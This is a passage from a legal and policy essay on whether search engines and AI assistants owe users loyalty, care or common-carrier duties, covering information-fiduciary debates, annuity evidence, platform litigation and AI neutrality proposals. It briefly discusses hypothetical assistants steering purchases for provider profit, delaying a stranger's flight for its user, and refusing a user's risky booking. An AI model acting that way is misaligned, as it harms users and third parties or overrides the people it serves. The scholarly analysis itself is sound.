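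Another trial court read the protection more broadly. Google had removed 231 websites linked to e-ventures, a firm that helps clients rank higher in searches. The firm argued that this made Google's public statements deceptive, including one that its policy was "not to censor search results". The court held that the First Amendment protected the removals regardless of their fairness or motive. If other courts followed that decision, Grimmelmann's test, which depends on punishing deception, would have little force.

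Whitney finds the result hard to reconcile with the many laws against deceptive advertising. She also doubts the comparison with newspapers. A supermarket's choice of what to put at eye level or by the till conveys information to shoppers, but few people would call the shop a publisher. She adds that the plaintiffs in such cases had far fewer resources than the companies they sued, and some had no lawyer, so the courts were under little pressure to examine the analogy closely. The Supreme Court did not discuss platforms' editorial rights at length until *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

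### Objections to the adviser theory

Grimmelmann presented a draft of his article at a conference in May 2013, where another law professor, Jane Bambauer, was the discussant. Rebecca Tushnet's *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (2013) contains notes of the exchange.

Bambauer doubted that an adviser differed much from a conduit. She argued that no sensible supporter of search neutrality believes in a perfect, unbiased ranking, so both theories end up looking for a range of acceptable behaviour. Grimmelmann replied that the difference matters most outside the dispute about bias, for example when search engines deal with spam or when copyright owners want control over search engines.

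A spammer who stuffs a website with popular search terms is a speaker looking for an audience, so a search engine acting as a conduit needs some reason to treat the site worse than others. A search engine acting as an adviser can rank it low simply because users don't want it.

The theories can also give different answers about ranking, a point Grimmelmann could have pressed harder. Suppose a search engine lists four of five equally good pizzerias and omits the fifth because of a grudge. If the engine is a conduit, it has treated the fifth pizzeria unfairly as a customer, but users have lost almost nothing. If the engine instead secretly sells first place to any restaurant at a fixed price, it treats the restaurants equally, but users get a paid recommendation that looks like honest advice. Bambauer's point holds best for disputes like Expedia's, where defining fairness as honest ranking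 by relevance would lead to the same result as Grimmelmann's theory. Even there, the theories differ on whether Expedia or the user has the right to complain.

Her other main objection was that if trust is enough to make a company a fiduciary, it is hard to say which companies would not be. She asked whether Yelp would be one too. Tushnet's notes record no direct answer, but the Communications of the ACM piece partly answers her by saying that loyalty is weaker where the advice is not personalised. Joke reviews of a T-shirt on Amazon, for example, may be useless to shoppers, but nobody wrote them for a particular shopper.

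Personalisation is a helpful but imprecise limit, since a site that sorts restaurants by the user's location is already personalising a little. Assistants fall well within it, because they answer one person and may know that person's budget, diet and past purchases. Courts are likely to want something more, such as the express or implied promise of loyalty that was missing in the English car finance case.

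Bambauer also asked whether Google would ever fail the honesty test, and whether anyone would know if it did. Bambauer and Grimmelmann discussed a change from August 2012, when Google began to lower the rankings of websites that received large numbers of copyright removal requests. Grimmelmann accepted that this change did not serve users' interests and worked against what they were looking for, but he thought it would pass his test because of the influence of copyright law. He admitted that this was a hard point. An exception for legal pressure may be sensible, but it would give a company another way to explain results that did not match its own view of relevance.

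Grimmelmann himself became more doubtful. His *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, a contribution to a symposium sceptical of Jack Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries, calls the inquiry into a large company's motives "hard-to-administer". Conflicts of interest are everywhere in online advice. Google's unpaid results compete with its paid ones for clicks, and Spotify has different deals with different music companies. A complete ban on conflicts would stop these services from giving most of their advice, while vague disclosure would leave users with almost no protection. Grimmelmann suggests that clear, specific rules might work better, although they would not really be fiduciary rules. He also concedes that the fiduciary model fails for a marketplace such as eBay, which cannot be loyal to buyers and sellers at once.

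Tushnet had a different worry, that sincere advice can be wrong. Google might give someone bad map directions without meaning to mislead, and a badly made thermometer might show scalding water as warm. The honesty test does not address either case. It suits questions with no single right answer, such as where to eat, but not factual ones, such as whether a road is open. In agency law terms, Grimmelmann's rule covers loyalty but omits most of the duty of care. That omission matters more for assistants, because people also ask them about medicine doses and filing deadlines.

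His later work clarifies where the conduit model applies. In an essay that he summarises on his blog, *The Laboratorium (3d ser.)*, he separates services that deliver speech, such as telephone and email, from services that select it, such as search engines. Rules that guarantee speakers access can work for delivery services, but he considers them "somewhere between counterproductive and nonsensical" for selection services, because listeners use those to choose among speakers. An AI assistant can do both within a minute, picking a plumber from forty candidates and then sending him the user's dictated message.

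## Information fiduciaries: the proposal, its critics and the evidence on fiduciary duty, 2014 to 2023

Grimmelmann wanted search engines to give loyal advice. In March 2014 Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, proposed a wider duty for online companies, based on the personal data they hold. He called a company with this duty an information fiduciary. Others had already suggested something similar. In a history of the idea on TeachPrivacy, Daniel Solove gives first credit to Ian Kerr, who observed in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Balkin's version became the influential one, partly because he tied it to free speech law.

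### Balkin's argument

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) considers what follows if a fiduciary holds someone's information instead of their money. A client who consults a lawyer about his debts has to describe them, and the lawyer may not sell that information or profit from it at the client's expense. Doctors and accountants have similar duties.

Balkin argues that some online companies are in much the same position. People depend on their services and must hand over sensitive information to use them. The companies learn a great deal about their users, who see little of what happens to the data. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he adds that the companies invite trust while keeping their operations secret, so users cannot check whether the companies deserve it.

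Balkin infers from this that companies have a duty not to use people's information against their interests. The duty would apply even if a company had promised nothing. Without it, users have only the terms of service, which the company can often rewrite. A fiduciary would also have to consider its conflicts of interest and might have to disclose how it uses data. Balkin expects the limits on self-dealing to vary with the service, and he does not want to treat Facebook exactly like a psychotherapist.

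American privacy laws can run into the First Amendment, because disclosing a fact is often a form of speech. In 2011, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. Balkin answers that the law already limits what fiduciaries may say. A stranger who hears about a man's debts may have a right to repeat what he heard, but the man's lawyer generally does not. If an online company is a fiduciary too, lawmakers can restrict what it does with users' data more tightly than they could if it were a stranger.

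This argument depends on the comparison with lawyers. Balkin accepts that the First Amendment cannot settle which businesses are enough like the professions. Legislators and judges have to decide that first, by looking at how much people rely on a service and what trust it encourages. He sees no reason to limit the category to professions that existed in 1791, when the states ratified the amendment. But if legislators could create a fiduciary relationship just by declaring it, they could escape free speech limits on regulating almost any business, so a court would probably want evidence that people actually depend on the business.

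Balkin also suggests that the police should need a warrant, or at least a good reason, to get sensitive information from an information fiduciary. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no constitutional protection for the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. Under Balkin's proposal, if an AI assistant's provider were an information fiduciary, a user's history with the assistant would be better protected than a caller's list of numbers.

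He treats this as a separate question from common carriage. Fiduciary status depends on the trust a service creates, whatever its size, so a small company that stores people's diaries might be an information fiduciary, while a very large one might not be if its customers confide nothing in it. This reasoning allows a company to be both a carrier and a fiduciary.

### Zittrain's bargain and the bills

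Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School developed the idea alongside Balkin. In 2014 he warned that Facebook could tilt a close election by showing voting reminders mainly to people likely to support one candidate. A law against false statements would not prevent this, because each reminder would be truthful. But the company would have used what it knew about people for its own political ends.

According to Balkin, Zittrain suggested that companies might volunteer for fiduciary status in return for government incentives such as tax breaks or legal immunities. In a 2016 article in The Atlantic, Balkin and Zittrain proposed that companies that accepted the duties would follow one federal standard instead of many state and local laws. As an example of the duties, they said a map service should not take a pancake restaurant's money to route a driver past it on the way to the airport. A weakness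 of a voluntary scheme is that the companies that earn the most from conflicts of interest have the most to lose by joining.

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a compulsory version of the proposal, the Data Care Act. Its loyalty clause would have barred online providers from using identifying data to benefit themselves at a user's expense if the use would cause foreseeable and material harm or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable person.

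In the earlier example of the $450 purchase, this clause would have helped the user less than ordinary agency law. The provider gained and the user lost, but a court might not regard $25 as material. If the assistant steered every shopper to the same seller, the provider also might not have used anybody's personal data.

The 2018 bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and a 2021 version also failed to become law. A 2019 New York privacy bill and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, a broader federal bill, failed too. No court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law when the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* appeared.

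The European Union did adopt the idea, but only for a narrow group of companies. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 places fiduciary duties on firms that help individuals control the sharing of their data. These firms may use the data only for that service, and may not base the service's price on how much a customer uses their other services. India's data protection law of 2023 calls companies "data fiduciaries", but Benthall and Shekman consider its effect closer to Europe's ordinary rules for companies that control personal data.

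### Loyalty to users and loyalty to shareholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School published *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* in 2019 and summarised it for an online *Symposium*. Their main example was Facebook, as it had been for Balkin. Pozen's blog post *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) called Balkin's proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

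Facebook's directors owe loyalty to its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for shareholders is often bad for users. Their examples are addictive use, divisive posts and weaker privacy, which they think mostly help Facebook's business. Directors who put users first might breach their duty to shareholders. If directors instead put profits ahead of users whenever the two conflicted, the fiduciary label would mean very little.

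Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), replies that Khan and Pozen confuse a company with its directors. Balkin's duty would bind Facebook itself, while Delaware corporate law binds the directors and requires them to pursue profit within the law. A board may not dump chemicals in a river to benefit shareholders, and it could not ignore a legal duty to users for that reason either. Directors who knowingly made the company break the law could be personally liable.

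Balkin's 2020 reply made a similar argument about directors' duty to obey the law. Khan and Pozen had reported that Balkin, in conversation, assumed directors' duties to shareholders would have to shrink, but Tuch thinks this is unnecessary.

Tuch's best evidence comes from finance. Goldman Sachs manages more than $1 trillion for customers and owes them fiduciary duties, while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. After the online toy shop eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman over the eToys share offering, and New York's highest court let the fiduciary claim go ahead. Neither the court nor Goldman's lawyers suggested that the directors' duties to shareholders barred the claim.

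Tuch has the better argument on the legal point, at least where a statute creates the duty. Directors still have personal reasons to favour profits, particularly if they own shares. Tuch accepts this and suggests better detection or heavier penalties, which any rule against a profitable practice may need.

### The conflict in advertising

Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it earns more when it collects more data and holds users' attention longer. Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to its users when its income depends on acting against their interests. They point out that Balkin had ruled out dismantling this business model.

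Tuch answers that the temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. Investment banks have many conflicts of interest, and he quotes a senior Morgan Stanley banker: "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." The law still makes these banks fiduciaries for much of their work. Tuch agrees that strict duties might force online companies to give up some income, but thinks this could be good.

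The comparison with banks is less reassuring than Tuch suggests. He notes that banks kept their conflicted business models largely intact under fiduciary law, partly because of client consent, contracts that modify the duties, and a lack of enforcement. The same factors could help an online company, which would probably find consent easier to get. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook users did not know that the company classified their interests and traits.

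In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog propose a related duty that would bar companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Users could not waive this duty, even by clicking a consent button, but courts would have to decide what users' best interests were.

Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison with doctors and lawyers. A doctor needs the patient's medical history to make an individual judgement, whereas Facebook could give people access to a communications network without tracking them across the internet. On this view, a platform is closer to a conduit. The objection is weaker against an assistant that compares mortgages or plans a diet, because it gives individual advice and needs personal details to do so well. Marks later built on this difference to argue that fiduciary theory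 suits AI better than it suited platforms.

Khan and Pozen think the First Amendment benefit Balkin promised is probably illusory. In 2018, in a case about notices that California required pregnancy centres to give, the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. The Court left room for rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, so Balkin's theory could still survive, but a legislature could not count on it.

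### Whether the label displaces stronger reform

Khan and Pozen blame many of the harms on Facebook's market dominance and business model, which a promise to look after data would not change. They would rather lawmakers consider breaking up companies or banning particular ways of earning money. They fear that fiduciary bills would use up the political will for such measures and make the companies look more trustworthy than they are. Mark Zuckerberg had already spoken favourably of the fiduciary idea, which is some reason to be suspicious of it.

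Tuch doesn't address this argument, except to note that strict fiduciary duties might themselves force the changes that Khan and Pozen want. Balkin answers it more fully in other writing. He has proposed making platforms' immunity for users' posts conditional on their becoming information fiduciaries, letting other applications connect to their services, and allowing regulators to inspect their algorithms, partly to enforce competition law.

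Balkin's package shows that the two kinds of reform are compatible in principle. Khan and Pozen made a prediction about politics, which is harder to check. In the years that followed, Congress passed neither the fiduciary bills nor a law to break up the platforms, so the United States offers no clear case of the weaker reform displacing the stronger one.

### Does fiduciary duty change conduct?

The argument about Facebook was mostly about law and incentives, but economists have direct evidence on fiduciary duty from American sales of annuities, insurance products that people buy to save for retirement. Sellers' commissions can vary by product, which gives them a reason to recommend one that is wrong for the buyer.

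In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi used one large company's sales records for deferred annuities to compare counties on either side of state borders, where customers are likely to be similar. Broker-dealers owed their clients a fiduciary duty under the common law of some states but not others. Registered investment advisers, who sold many of the same products, owed one in every state, so they served as a check.

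The economists found that fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 growing at 3% a year, that would add about $9,000 over twenty years.

The duty could have had this effect by stopping brokers from recommending poor products, or by raising costs and pushing some firms out of the market, leaving a different mix of sellers. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi found evidence that the duty constrained bad advice directly. Their data covered only one company's annuities, so they could not see whether some customers would have done better with a different kind of investment. Neighbouring states may also differ in other ways that affect brokers, although the comparison with registered advisers reduces that problem.

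In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2020), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang examined a change in federal policy by studying variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers paid brokers from nothing to more than 10% of the customer's payment, and tended to pay more for annuities with higher expenses. Sales were roughly five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

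A rule the U.S. Labor Department issued in 2016 was meant to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. After the Department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Insurers also shifted their offerings toward cheaper products. Egan, Ge and Tang estimated that investors were better off as a result.

A federal appeals court struck the rule down in March 2018, before all of it had taken effect. The fall in sales therefore partly reflects how firms prepared for a duty, and is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved after years under it. Comparing sales before and after a rule is also less reliable than comparing neighbouring counties, because other things in the market change over time. And people who stopped buying expensive annuities did not necessarily buy something better.

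Both studies are more encouraging than Levitt and Syverson's work on estate agents, who already owed their clients full loyalty. The findings are compatible, because a duty can reduce disloyalty without ending it. A duty may also work better where somebody can check the advice. Anyone can read the fees in an annuity contract, but nobody knows what a house would have sold for a week later. An assistant's choice between the same item at $425 and $450 is also easy to check, while its choice of a holiday is harder to check.

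Part of the improvement in the annuity market came from insurers changing what they offered. A duty on providers might likewise have much of its effect by changing the deals they sign with sellers. The other party to such a deal can also be liable under fiduciary law. Solove cites a 1965 case in which a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. A seller that knowingly paid a disloyal provider to steer users could face a similar claim.

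### From legal duty to design

In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to assistants, when Siri and Alexa were leading examples. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent, and puts users' interests first.

Under these criteria, a designer first removes clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn money for the system's creators. The assistant must prominently disclose any remaining conflict to the user. The designer must also let users or auditors see the system's goals, and should preferably let users adjust the balance between goals such as price, speed and privacy. Other criteria cover explaining decisions, tracking where data came from and warning users about privacy risks.

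Aguirre and colleagues also want providers to earn money from people's use of the assistant, not from what it does. A subscription would meet this requirement, as would including the assistant in the price of a phone, but a commission on each purchase would not. This goes further than Balkin's proposal because it requires a change of business model. They do not think disclosure is enough, because companies either hide warnings in terms that nobody reads or repeat them until people stop noticing. They concede that subscriptions might make loyal assistants too expensive for poorer users.

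They are too optimistic when they suggest that an assistant could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no salary or pride to protect. Even an assistant sold by subscription can pick up priorities in training that its user does not share, as in Riedl and Desai's example of one that pays extra to oppose animal cruelty.

Loyalty can also go too far. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a case from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally double-books dinner with his wife and a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user does, within some fixed ethical limits. They admit that this would do little to restrain unscrupulous users.

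Benthall and Shekman wrote their procedure for organisations that owe fiduciary duties and use AI for part of their work. They do not take a position on which systems should have such duties. A designer or auditor answers six groups of questions in order, because the early answers affect the later ones. The last column of the table applies the steps to an imaginary assistant that books a family's holidays.

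| Step | What the designer must settle | The holiday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The setting, its purpose, and its roles and rules | Booking travel within a budget |
| Identification | Who the principals are, and whether some have priority | The family, and not the hotels or airlines |
| Assessment | What the principals' best interests are, and how to find out | Cost, comfort and safety, judged from past trips and stated wishes |
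| Aggregation | How to combine interests that conflict | One parent wants a beach, the other wants museums |
| Loyalty | Whether the system serves those interests | Hotels that pay commission get no extra weight |
| Care | What level of prudence the setting requires | The assistant checks visa rules before it pays |

Assessment is difficult because people's behaviour is a poor guide to their interests. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always books the cheapest flight may care only about money, or may never have noticed that a better one cost $5 more. People also hire fiduciaries partly because they make mistakes on their own. Benthall and Shekman are more cautious about inferring interests from behaviour than Aguirre and colleagues, who thought an assistant should ideally learn its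 values from its user's choices.

Benthall and Shekman describe the underlying decision with a standard equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β E( V(s′) | s, a ) ]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, and r(s, a) is the immediate benefit of taking action a. The last term is the expected value of the next situation, s′. The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how much future benefits count.

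Suppose one printer costs $60 less than another but uses $20 more ink in each of the next four years. If the assistant discounts future costs by a factor β of 0.9 a year, the extra ink counts as about $62, so it should buy the more expensive printer. If β is 0.8, the ink counts as about $47, so it should buy the cheaper one. The designer's choice of β therefore determines which printer the assistant buys, even though no seller paid anyone.

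The law sometimes gives designers a standard they can use, as it does for investing but not for shopping. Trustees in many American states must follow the prudent investor rule, which draws on modern portfolio theory and is a firmer basis for design than one client's past behaviour.

Designers must also decide whether loyalty means following instructions or serving the user's best interests. Benthall and Shekman mention an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. That seems harmless, but an assistant that refused to book a risky holiday would be overriding its user. Agency law gives the principal control throughout the relationship, so a provider that claimed to be the user's agent would find it hard to justify many such departures from the user's instructions, even well-meant ones.

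Neither design paper tested a working assistant. Benthall and Shekman call their questions "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with unsettled law, because courts can review a fiduciary's conduct afterwards. They suggest lawmakers could eventually define a safe harbour, a set of steps that would count as compliance.

In written answers to the U.S. Senate, Hartzog (2023) wrote that the more vulnerable people are to language models, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality lawmakers should demand from the companies that deploy them. Under this approach, a provider whose assistant has access to users' medical histories would owe users much stronger duties than one whose assistant only converts miles to kilometres.

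## Common carriage for platforms and AI models, 2021 to 2026

While Congress considered bills to make online companies loyal to their users, some states tried to regulate those companies as common carriers. State politicians objected that a few companies could silence a candidate or hide a competitor, and they wanted the companies to treat everyone equally, as railways and telephone companies had to.

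### Platforms that must carry every view

Justice Clarence Thomas made the legal argument for treating platforms as common carriers in April 2021, in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. The case was about whether Donald Trump, as president, could block critics from his Twitter account, and it became moot when he left office. Thomas agreed that the U.S. Supreme Court should end the case, but he wrote a separate opinion about the platforms' power, which no other justice joined. He thought platforms resembled telephone companies because they carry information from one user to another, especially where one company dominates. People could still communicate in other ways, but he thought these were no more a real substitute than swimming is for a toll bridge. He suggested that legislatures might therefore be able to require platforms to serve everyone.

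The next month, Florida passed a law that forbids large platforms from banning political candidates, requires them to apply their own standards consistently, and gives special protection to news organisations and to posts by or about candidates. Texas followed in September. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton*, the Texas law prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from moderating posts based on viewpoint. The Texas law is closer to ordinary common carriage than Florida's, which gives candidates and news organisations privileges.

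Two trade associations, NetChoice and CCIA, challenged both laws, and the federal appeals courts split. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, one court held that platforms exercise editorial discretion protected by the First Amendment, while the other held that moderating posts is not expression.

In July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back in *Moody v. NetChoice* because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their guidelines to decide what a feed shows and in what order, and that a state may not interfere just because it would prefer a different mix of messages. The majority did not directly decide whether platforms are common carriers, but this reasoning leaves little room for carrier duties over feeds.

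The ruling leaves more room to regulate other services. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority suggested that a service transmitting direct messages may involve less editorial choice than a feed and may not create an expressive product. The advocacy group Public Knowledge thought a state might still be able to stop a payment processor or a transport company from refusing customers over their politics.

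The majority also did not decide how to treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, asking whether any human being would have made an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine which posts those were.

Florida relied on this doubt when its case returned to the trial court, arguing that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms choose what each user sees. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected that argument because people write the platforms' standards and build the algorithms that enforce them. But Judge Robert Hinkle thought a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching might have to accept more regulation.

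Hinkle also found that no platform could obey one provision of the Florida law. It forbids platforms to use algorithms that place candidates' posts ahead of or below other content, but every post in a feed is ahead of some posts and below others. The state replied that the law requires chronological order, although the text does not say so.

Neither case has produced a final ruling on the laws themselves. Hinkle sent the Florida case to a trial without a jury, which was due in September 2026 according to *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026). At the time of his order, both sides were still following the parts of an early injunction that had survived appeal. The Texas case returned to its trial court in November 2024, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*. CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) says the remaining question in that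 case is whether the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

### Ohio's suit against Google

Ohio tried to reach a similar result without passing a law. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier under the state's common law. He complained that Google put its own products above its competitors' and showed people what was profitable instead of what was most useful. The first complaint fits carrier law, which forbids undue preferences, but the second is closer to Grimmelmann's idea of a disloyal adviser.

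In May 2022, a judge refused to dismiss Ohio's suit against Google (Ohio Attorney General, *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit*, 2022). But the trial court ruled for Google in August 2025, and an appeals court agreed on June 8, 2026.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion by Judge Andrew King. A common carrier in Ohio must transport other people's property and offer to do so for the whole public without distinction. King distinguished the user's query from the results Google returns. Google may have some duty to accept the query unaltered, but Yost's complaint was about the results page. King wrote that "[t]raditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport," whereas Google creates the results page by ranking, filtering and arranging it.

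His reasoning about serving the whole public is less convincing. He pointed out that courts usually regulate carriers by reviewing their prices, and Google's users pay nothing. The lack of a price makes a remedy harder to design, but it doesn't show that Google picks its customers. Anyone can type a query, and a free service can still treat people unequally.

Yost also argued that Google had become so important that the public interest justified regulating it. King answered that this principle, which the U.S. Supreme Court used in 1876 to uphold price limits for grain warehouses, allows legislatures to act but does not let judges create new common carriers. He added that imposing common-carrier duties on search results would probably raise First Amendment and federal preemption problems. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, thinks the court contradicted itself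 by leaving the matter to legislators while suggesting that the Constitution would stop them. He expects the state to drop the case now that Yost has left office, though he half-jokingly predicts new suits over AI-written results.

At a hearing in April, King asked whether a win for Ohio would also expose ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). His opinion makes that very unlikely in Ohio, because an assistant usually writes the whole answer, while a page of search results at least links to pages other people wrote.

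### Transmission without change

Federal law supports the same conclusion more directly. Section 153 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company is a common carrier under that statute only to the extent that it sells this service to the public. By contrast, an "information service" offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information, among other things.

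Suppose a tenant asks an assistant in twenty words whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and receives a three-hundred-word answer. She chose the question but not the wording of the answer or the sources consulted, and the assistant did not relay the answer unchanged from someone else. This exchange fits the description of an information service almost word for word. Sending a dictated letter unchanged would be closer to common carriage, as it would be to Europe's mere conduit, but few people subscribe to an assistant for that alone.

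Even companies that carry data with little change have avoided classification as common carriers. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission classified broadband internet access as telecommunications and adopted "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or charging websites for priority. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the rules in January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The court did not have to defer to the Commission's reading of the statute, because the U.S. Supreme Court had ended such deference six months earlier. It interpreted the statute itself and concluded that broadband is an information service because it lets customers retrieve information stored elsewhere, even if somebody else created it.

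If broadband is not telecommunications, an assistant that writes answers has no realistic chance of qualifying as telecommunications. The Commission's losing interpretation would not have helped an assistant qualify either, because it separated the line from the services people reach over it, and an assistant is one of those services.

A legislature could still write a new statute. California passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022. A rule for AI would have to specify what must be treated equally, since it could not rely on the idea of an unaltered message.

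### A neutrality rule for the model layer

A provider that did not build its own model sends each request to a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The developer's model produces an output, and the provider pays the developer based on usage.

The comparison with carriers works better for this wholesale trade. The developer advertises access to businesses generally and charges a published price, so a court would have the rate that King could not find for Google's search engine. The typical dispute is about whether a customer can get the model, how fast and at what price, which a regulator can examine without deciding what an ideal answer would contain. The developer resembles a carrier in its dealings with customers, but it is not a neutral conduit because the model still composes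 its output.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law based on this resemblance. It would bar developers that sell access to their models from unreasonably discriminating among similarly situated customers in access, speed, price or quality of service. The rule would also cover a developer's own products and companies it invests in. If Google's coding tool got a new model in March, for example, Google would need a good reason to make competing tools wait until June.

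The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* would let developers sell different levels of service at different prices, as long as they did not discriminate among customers who bought the same level. The proposal makes exceptions for unlawful activity, AI efforts by hostile countries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

Ramzanali and Rajan include a sample statute. Its general rule copies the carrier's ban on undue preferences from Title 47. It then lists particular practices that developers must avoid:

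- Selling a model in a bundle with a product that it does not need
- Giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- Charging customers for switching to another model or using several
- Using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer

Developers would also have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their policies on quality.

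The draft is aimed at large general-purpose models, but its definition of a foundation model covers almost any software that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs. The definition has no minimum size, so a small company selling a spam filter might have a telephone company's duties. The exception for misuse also seems misworded, because it excuses developers from protecting against fraud and security incidents when the evident aim is to let them refuse service in order to do so. A developer could probably still defend such a refusal as reasonable, but it should not have to rely on that.

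The ban on bundles could make it harder for assistants to be loyal to users. It might prevent a phone maker that also sells access to its own model from including an assistant in the price of the phone, an arrangement Aguirre and colleagues preferred to earning commissions.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps people write code. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, was in talks to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and on May 5 the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed.

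Less than a month later, before either company had announced a sale, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off direct access to several Claude models within five days. Windsurf made this public on June 3. Some of its users complained, and some moved to competing tools.

Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". On June 5, at a TechCrunch conference, co-founder Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic wanted to serve customers who would keep working with it, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to another possible motive, which Anthropic did not mention. Its own coding tool, Claude Code, competed directly with Windsurf.

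Only the shortage of capacity resembles an excuse a common carrier could give. A railway may turn people away because a train is full, but not because of who is about to buy their employer. Kaplan's explanation makes sense for an ordinary supplier, which can choose its customers and has no obligation to help a competitor.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off. It probably would, although Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to other makers of coding tools. The sample statute expressly covers customers connected with the developer but has no provision on customers connected with its competitors. A court that accepted this argument would deny protection to the customers most likely to need it, so the draft should address them expressly.

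The episode shows that a developer can seriously damage a customer at a few days' notice, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm to the market. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought the rest of the company in July 2025. Windsurf later offered more than twenty models, with one based on Claude as the default. In January 2026, however, Anthropic reportedly restricted another developer, xAI, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, which meant blocking a customer of its own customer.

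### Do rival models keep developers in check?

The economic argument for regulation begins with the cost of training a model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observe in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that developers spend heavily before they sell anything and very little on each further use. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce, a developer that sells 10 billion answers needs 11 cents for each to break even, while one that sells 100 billion needs only 2 cents. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one, and scarce data, chips and skilled staff make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

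Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They suggested that regulators might have to treat leading developers like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access and standards for quality and safety. They expected much stronger competition among less advanced models. They also thought concentration might benefit safety, since developers facing less competition might spend more time on it.

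The market is concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. But OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, which supports the reply that competition restrains developers, because one that mistreats its customers may soon lose them to a better model.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of temporary leaders, which they call "serial monopoly", can be as harmful as one permanent monopolist. For a few months after a major release, each leader's customers have no equal alternative, and the leader could use that time to gain a lasting advantage in applications. OpenAI's loss of market share is evidence against the fear that early leads become permanent, but a start-up may not survive long enough to benefit from the next change of leader.

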